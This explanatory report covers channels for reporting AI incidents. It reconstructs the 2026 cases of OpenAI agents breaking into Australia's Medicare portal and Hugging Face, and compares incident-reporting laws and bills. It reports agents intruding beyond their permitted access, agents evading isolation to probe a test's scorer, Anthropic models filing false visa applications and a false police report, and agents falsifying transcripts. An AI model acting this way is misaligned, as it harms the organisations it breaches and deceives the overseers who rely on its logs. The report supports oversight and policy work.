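# AI incident reporting channels: who notifies, in confidence, and what affected states are told

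## What is an AI incident reporting channel, and what is it for?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) the company's warning of 10 September went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction.)

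An AI incident reporting channel is an agreed way for AI developers, compute providers and governments to tell one another quickly, and at first in confidence, that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Developers here are the companies that train advanced models, and compute providers rent out the data-centre hardware on which the models run. A channel exists only once the parties have agreed in advance who sends messages, who receives them, and what kind of event requires or invites one (the trigger).

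### Incidents, near misses and notifications

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or a serious breach. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. A notification is a message sent promptly to someone who must act, reporting that a particular incident has happened.

Researchers and legislators define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents. In their sequence, a hazard is a flaw in the system. It becomes a "situation" when the system meets an outside environment, and the situation can then produce either kind of event. Suppose a company leaves a password where its coding agent can find it (the hazard) and connects the agent to the internet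 (the situation). If the agent tries the password on a hospital's server and is refused, that is a near miss. If it gets in and deletes records, that is a harm event.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents largely by harm that has already occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, falls somewhere between. Its "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

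An AI agent could break into a government server, read some internal files and leave. The EU's list of incidents covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The intrusion doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, yet the people who run the server need to know about it at once. That is a reason to count serious breaches as incidents whether or not they cause visible damage.

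### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" for at least three different activities. The most careful attempt to separate them is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum published the brief on 12 May 2026 and presented the same scheme two days later at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency.

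| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After the event, within a set period | Real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
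| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety findings, not prompted by any particular incident. For example, one company might find a phrasing that makes models ignore their safeguards and tell the others. Another example is a group that the US government announced in July 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and operators of essential services are to exchange the software vulnerabilities that advanced models find and coordinate their responses. Incident reporting requires an event that meets a defined threshold, and the duty to report usually comes from law or an agreement. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, repairing the damage and preventing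 a repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's workshop slides list response as "bi-directional / multi-directional", where the brief has "depends on context". The difference is small, but the slides are closer to what a response needs, because a victim who has just received an alert will have questions.

The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the three apart. Companies will share less if mentioning a weakness in a sharing group creates a legal duty to report it. If the law defines reportable incidents too broadly, serious reports will get lost among trivial ones. And receiving reports does not give a government people who can act on them. These are good reasons, but the Forum's members would have to do the reporting and have an interest in narrow triggers and generous deadlines. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

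The Frontier Model Forum defines incident reporting as reporting to "a designated government body or authority". Its brief includes affected parties under response, but does not settle who tells them about the incident. Notification, as defined earlier, is broader because it goes to whoever must act, which may be a hospital, a foreign ministry or a regulator.

### Four routes for a message

A developer can report an incident to its home state, the country with legal authority over it. That government can question the company, order it to keep its records and, in a grave case, use emergency powers. The White House has pressed this route hardest. In October 2026, the administration's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) declared that notification and repair were not optional. It did so after Anthropic told the authorities that its Claude models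 had, among other things, submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. The statement named no penalties for lateness, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish account of reporting by Axios.

If this were the only route, a victim abroad would learn of an incident only if the developer's government chose to tell them. The public and rival developers with the same flaw in their systems might hear nothing. The administration's framework for advanced models, as industry sources described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

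AI developers can report incidents to one another. They build similar systems and can expect similar failures, so what goes wrong at one company is useful for the others to know. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share findings about exploitable flaws, threats to the models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no example, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were. If this were the only channel, governments, developers outside the Forum, and an organisation whose server an agent had entered would not be told. The Forum wants to bring in more companies and is exploring what it might share with governments.

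In the developer-to-affected-party channel, the developer notifies the person or organisation whose systems, data or safety the incident has touched. Only the operator of a compromised system can fix the vulnerability and search its own logs, and notifying it directly avoids delays in ministries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised in October 2026 to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He set no deadline, and the promise does not limit how long the company may take to become confident.

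Organisations that receive alerts should also be able to report incidents to the developer through this channel. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that can send alerts but has nobody to receive them will miss some of its own failures. Where this is the only channel, other organisations with the same weakness stay exposed, and a government may not find out that the same intruder has accessed several of its agencies. The public may not find out either, because OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them and otherwise publishes a general account.

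In government-to-government reporting, the home state tells the affected state, meaning a country whose government, infrastructure or residents the incident has touched or may touch. An official message reaches people who can warn a whole country. It can also establish that an intrusion was an accident before the affected state takes it for an attack. This is one reason for rivals to want such a line, and the United States and China agreed on one for AI incidents in September 2026. But the home state can pass on only what it knows, so this route depends on the developer having reported first. It also depends on the home state being willing to embarrass one of its own companies. Even then, the affected state's government may not pass the message on to the operator of the damaged system.

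Affected states do not seem content to wait to be told about incidents. In October 2026, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI firms directly for immediate details, The Straits Times reported. Any single reporting route leaves out somebody who needs to act, so a working channel has to join at least two, and someone has to be responsible for sending the second message once the first has arrived.

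### Aims that pull against each other

A channel can give fast warning, help people learn from failures, support accountability and protect secrets. It cannot do all four equally well, and most disputes over design are about which one to favour.

Speed conflicts with accuracy. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before anyone contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form assumes that the developer has already found the root cause. The usual remedy is to report in stages, with a short first alert, then updates, then a final account of causes. The European Commission's draft template works roughly this way. The first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and the final report gives the definitive cause.

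Staging does less to resolve the conflict between learning and accountability. An engineer who expects a fine or press coverage has a reason to say little. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and observe that few systems pursue both goals, because learning favours voluntary reports and protection for reporters, while accountability favours mandatory reports and penalties. They suggest building separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, from pilots to airport staff. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related case for confidential reporting in AI. Developers fear for their reputations if people associate them with unsafe agents, and confidentiality might make them less reluctant to report. The paper also raises the risk that attackers could send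 false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. A receiver who must act within the hour therefore needs some way to verify the sender.

There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. An exact description of an unrepaired flaw shows the next attacker how to exploit it, and a full report may also reveal trade secrets or intelligence. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that when reports stay inside the developer, outsiders can neither analyse the failure nor hold the developer to account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an approach used in other fields, in which reporters may stay confidential or anonymous and the receiving body circulates summaries of common events to agencies, companies or the public. These summaries would help others learn from incidents, but they would not give the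 operator of a system that an agent entered yesterday the specific details they need.

### Why public incident databases cannot give early warning

A government without a reporting channel could try to rely on the public record, which includes two large catalogues of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Volunteers submit entries to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles they happened to read, and human editors check the submissions. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them.

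Both depend largely on someone having already published the story. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and an entry: the harm must be detectable; somebody must recognise it as an AI failure; a record must survive; the record must reach a person who reports it; the database must pick up the report; and the report must fit the database's definition. An intrusion by an agent inside a developer's own laboratory can be stopped at the first or second filter while nobody reads the logs, and at the fourth while the company keeps quiet. The resulting entries are skewed towards dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers and include few cases of slow or diffuse harm elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) likewise finds that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

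Incident databases also lag behind events. They usually date an incident by its report, which can come days or months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). An emergency response may require information within hours or even minutes, as Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild*. A faster database would still lack most of the detail, because the developer holds the activity logs and the press seldom sees them. The databases remain useful for slower work. Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' counts as a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm and use them, with other data, to estimate trends.

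Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a quicker public source, collecting more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system covertly pursued goals that its users or developer did not intend, or behaved in a related way. Such monitoring could in principle detect signs of an incident within minutes of a post. But it depends on a user noticing something odd and sharing it, and an agent on an internal research task may have no such user. In those cases, the first people able to give a warning work for the developer, and they need someone to report to.

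### The design choices

Whoever sets up a channel must decide which events count, including whether near misses do. They must also decide who has to notify, how soon, and whether that duty extends beyond developers to compute providers and outside testers. Each company and government needs a named sender and receiver. The channel also needs rules on confidentiality and how long it lasts, and on how much technical detail the first alert should include and how much can follow. An affected state needs enough information to respond, from a source it has reason to believe, and someone must be responsible for telling it, even when the two governments concerned are rivals.

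## What did the incidents of 2026 show about late warning?

Before the victim of an AI incident can act on a warning, somebody has to notice the event, work out whose system caused it, decide to tell the victim, and get the message to a person who can use it. Each of those steps failed at least once in 2026, and two cases are documented well enough to date the failures. Australia learned of the June Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. In the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the company caught the intruder days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

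### The Medicare portal

In training, OpenAI gives its models research questions like those users ask, which the models are meant to answer from published statistics. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement.

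Information Age traced the next steps using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. OpenAI later said the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

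Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the official investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because of the Hugging Face break-in. After July, it searched old training and evaluation runs for other organisations its agents had affected. It might have had no reason to look if Hugging Face had not caught its intruder. By OpenAI's account, the search covered billions of runs and 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. The security team had written up the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened.

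The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, and the findings varied widely in seriousness. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration data and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI could not say how much of this the department had meant to leave open. A crime-mapping tool in New South Wales had returned configuration data and operational logs. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI later added a fifth service, a fire-history database in New South Wales. If a company sorts such a list before it tells anyone, it delays notice of the clear case as well as the doubtful ones.

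That seems to be roughly what happened. Another four weeks passed between the internal write-up and the first message to Australia. OpenAI said it aimed to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on the company's statement and the Guardian's reporting. The company now concedes it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

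OpenAI's email of 10 September gave few details. In five paragraphs, the company described a "security vulnerability" found during a review of model activity, recommended that the agency investigate, and offered a briefing. It also told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. This is a serious mistake for whoever runs the server, because a stolen credential keeps working until someone replaces it. OpenAI had investigated for four weeks and still got this point wrong, which weakens the case for having waited.

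Earlier in September Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Either Altman knew and the company passed up a chance to tell the government at the highest level, or the news had not reached him for weeks.

### Twelve days in the wrong inbox

The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia's staff checked the mailbox for security tip-offs once a day and opened the message at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later. On Monday the cybersecurity team began checking whether the flaw was real, and its head warned other executives about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September.

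Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach over the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after an email offering them. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

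The wording of the email probably delayed the response as much as the address did. The email disclosed that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, but it opened with a vulnerability and recommended a fix. Services Australia treated it as a vulnerability report, and staff tested whether the flaw existed and began to fix it. A message that began "our agent was inside your server in June, and this is what it took" would have given them a reason to call OpenAI that afternoon.

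OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to repeat the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates and more monitoring during training. He also said that the review of old tests would now go back to November 2025. If the review finds more intrusions, some victims will get notice almost a year after the event.

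Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". A developer can only meet that timescale from the day it discovers the access. In the Medicare case, reporting that quickly would have removed most of the four-week delay after 12 August but would not have shortened the eight weeks before it.

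### Hugging Face: the victim knew first

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's public platform, where developers publish AI models and datasets, while taking an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

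METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators think the agents were mostly looking for information on how the test's automatic scorer worked.

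Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. On 16 July, the company disclosed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the agents. Its staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines. The company advised users to replace any access tokens as a precaution. With OpenAI's logs, it could have given more specific advice, since OpenAI's agents had collected 14 users' credentials on 10 July.

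OpenAI got in touch the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July rather than 17 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, but the responders saw no link to Hugging Face.

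The link emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had found among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

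So for three days the two companies had been in contact, each with half of the evidence and no reason to compare it. Unlike anything in the Medicare case, this was a failure of attribution, because Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but could not find out whose it was. It might have found out sooner if a shared channel had let it send the server and account names to every large AI developer at once. OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion itself, so a quick answer is far from certain. Still, searching logs for one known account is much less work than checking billions of runs for anything suspicious.

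In the meantime, Hugging Face had reported a crime by an unknown person. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. The same mistake could be harder to clear up between rival governments.

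### How far to trust the dates

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side of these events comes from OpenAI. On 24 July, Reuters reported that the company had failed to notice the hack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and somebody had alerted the FBI. According to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, gives the same order of events.

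METR's investigation is the closest thing to an outside check, but it does not cover who knew what. OpenAI set the period it examined, 26 June to 13 July, which ended before Hugging Face went public. OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs. The investigators acknowledge these limits, and they did read agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. For 16 to 21 July, the best corroboration of OpenAI's account is that Hugging Face's statements are consistent with it.

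### Signals that stopped halfway

OpenAI says its staff saw parts of the problem three times before July, so "failure to detect" is a little too simple a description of what happened there.

On or around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal software service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, tightened the rules, and resumed the tests on 7 July, when the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

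In each case somebody noticed a warning sign, but the information either went no further or reached someone who treated it as a technical nuisance. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It plans to define severity levels at which staff must escalate, and to specify who decides on containment and on notifying affected parties.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found an even earlier sign. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times in September, describes his evidence that OpenAI agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who looked at the evidence said the activity resembled an attempt to map the network, and they saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI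 replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. OpenAI's August report does mention an agent using a Hugging Face user's credential that day, but the researchers said the probing went further than that.

Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack, though that is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI's handling of the alerts it did receive gives reason to doubt it. A warning in May would at least have given Hugging Face two months to look at its defences. Outside researchers have also tied OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them publicly.

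### The cases side by side

Less is on record about the year's other incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If the victims learned of the breaches only when the public did, the first of them waited at least three months to be told.

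An Anthropic model under test sent fictitious visa applications, which were especially hard for the recipient to catch. A false application looks like an ordinary form and leaves none of the traces that a break-in does, so a visa office depends more on the developer to tell it.

Google's Gemini models were involved in intrusions in May, and confirmation came only in September, after a press report.

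| Event | First detection, and by whom | Developer knew | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face, from 13 May | In part by OpenAI, by August; probing found by an outside researcher in September | In part by August | Date unknown; OpenAI says it gave notice privately | In part on 26 August, by OpenAI; more in September, by Reuters |
| Gemini intrusions, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |
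| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August, OpenAI's review of old runs | By 12 August | 10 September by email, read 11 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | By 16 July, Hugging Face's monitoring | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, attacker unknown; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown, by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
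| Anthropic test model sends visa applications, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown | October |

Only two of the table's six rows give a firm date for notice to the affected party. Both are for OpenAI, which has faced a parliamentary inquiry and considerable press attention. With the other dates missing, the table doesn't show that other developers gave notice faster.

### Which delays a channel could shorten

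OpenAI can warn people quickly when it has a routine for doing so. The agents took over an internal service on its network that ran on software from the company JFrog. Responders found the takeover on 5 July, and OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog the next day. Software firms have long had a routine for such reports, in which the finder sends a description of the flaw to a published address and offers to help.

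The Medicare email looks like the same routine applied to the wrong kind of event. It described a flaw and went to the mailbox for reporting flaws. But OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw, so the agency needed to search its logs and replace credentials as well as repair the software. No comparable routine existed for telling an outside organization that an AI system had broken into its systems.

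Agreeing on a contact address is the easiest of the repairs. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to a mailbox that staff opened once a day. If OpenAI had known whom to call and had made clear what had happened, most of its twelve-day wait for a reply could have been cut to hours.

To shorten the delay in deciding to notify victims, companies need a deadline, or at least a person inside the company whose job is to decide. OpenAI spoke to Hugging Face the day it made the connection, but took four weeks to write to Australia. Two cases are too few to establish why, but one plausible reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing and so could not press anyone for an answer. If that is right, companies find it easiest to delay warning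 the victims who most need it.

A notification deadline cannot shorten the time it takes a developer to discover an incident. If a rule had obliged OpenAI to notify Australia within 24 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard around 13 August, still eight weeks after the agent got in. Two thirds of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

Shortening the delay requires better monitoring inside the companies, but the logs may be unreliable. METR's team found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers also need someone to receive reports from outside, because Hugging Face noticed the July attack first and an independent researcher found the probing of its servers in May.

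## What must developers already report, and to whom?

No AI incident law in force in 2026 clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Several laws require AI developers to report incidents, but the American ones mostly cover only incidents involving death, injury or enormous losses. Under nearly all of these laws, American or not, developers report to whichever authority supervises them.

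### State, European and Chinese law

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | First report due | Recipient | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Death or injury after tampering with a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services; where lives are at risk, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
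| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
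| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | As in Article 55, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As in Article 55 | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | As in Article 55 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | Administrative fines |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (in force since November 2025) | Operators of the affected network | Cyber incidents above a set severity | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |

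California's threshold for reporting is high. A developer must report if someone is killed or injured because of unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or because the developer lost control of a model. It must also report if a catastrophic risk occurs, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the rule on models that deceive their developers applies before anyone is harmed. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

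New York copied most of California's definitions but cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, list all three states' laws among those it would displace.

The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that without a stated period, there is no moment at which a company can be in breach of the duty.

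The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets the missing deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Signing is a way of showing compliance with Article 55, so a signatory that ignores the deadlines risks a fine under the Act.

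Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as sifting job applicants or helping to run a power grid. It is the only one of these rules that requires developers to report to the country where the harm happened. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, partly undoes this. According to Schwab and colleagues, a defined class of providers now reports to the AI Office instead of going through member states. The Omnibus also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems.

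China's measures require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and did enough damage, the hospital would have to report within hours, regardless of who built the agent. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to report illegal content and illegal use, but don't set a deadline in hours.

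The United States has a similar law for victims, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives operators in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Operators don't have to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Such laws work only when the victim has noticed something, so Hugging Face could have complied with one in July, but Services Australia could not have done so until September.

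### Two bills in Congress

A nationwide reporting duty for developers would need an act of Congress, and two bills from the summer of 2026 would create one. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report any reportable activity within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred, and sooner if serious harm was imminent or ongoing.

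The bill's reporting triggers are much wider than California's. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not it succeeds. Theft of model weights would also count, as would an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success. The developer would also have to report that a model could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

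Reporting a capability is useful, but it differs from reporting an incident because nothing has happened yet. The Commerce Department could receive a capability report on almost every new frontier model, and officials would have to find the one report about a break-in among them.

Behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test is exempt only if the test was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a developer might try to claim this exemption by arguing that the test was meant to elicit hacking.

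The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report of imminent or continuing serious harm. The bill allows the Secretary to share reports with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. It has no provision for telling the victim or a foreign government. State reporting laws would stay in place, so a California developer might have to report the same event twice. However, no state could use the federal report to regulate the developer.

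Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. It covers every developer above 10^26 operations, with no minimum revenue. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control of a model.

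Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential channel that would also accept reports from the public. Until regulations added more, a developer would have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary would have no power to demand documents, which is a serious weakness if the first report is that short, and the Moran bill is better on this point.

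The FRONTIER bill would replace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It has no clause making the ban on state rules depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the ban could remain. Developers would then not have to report incidents under either the federal duties or the state rules.

Both bills lapse if this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them. The next Congress may be more willing. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sees signs of supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he is less sure of them than of majorities for export controls. According to his *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate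 seats.

### What the White House has asked for

The administration's first step was the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. The companies promised internal controls, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee those teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of these is a promise to notify anyone of an incident.

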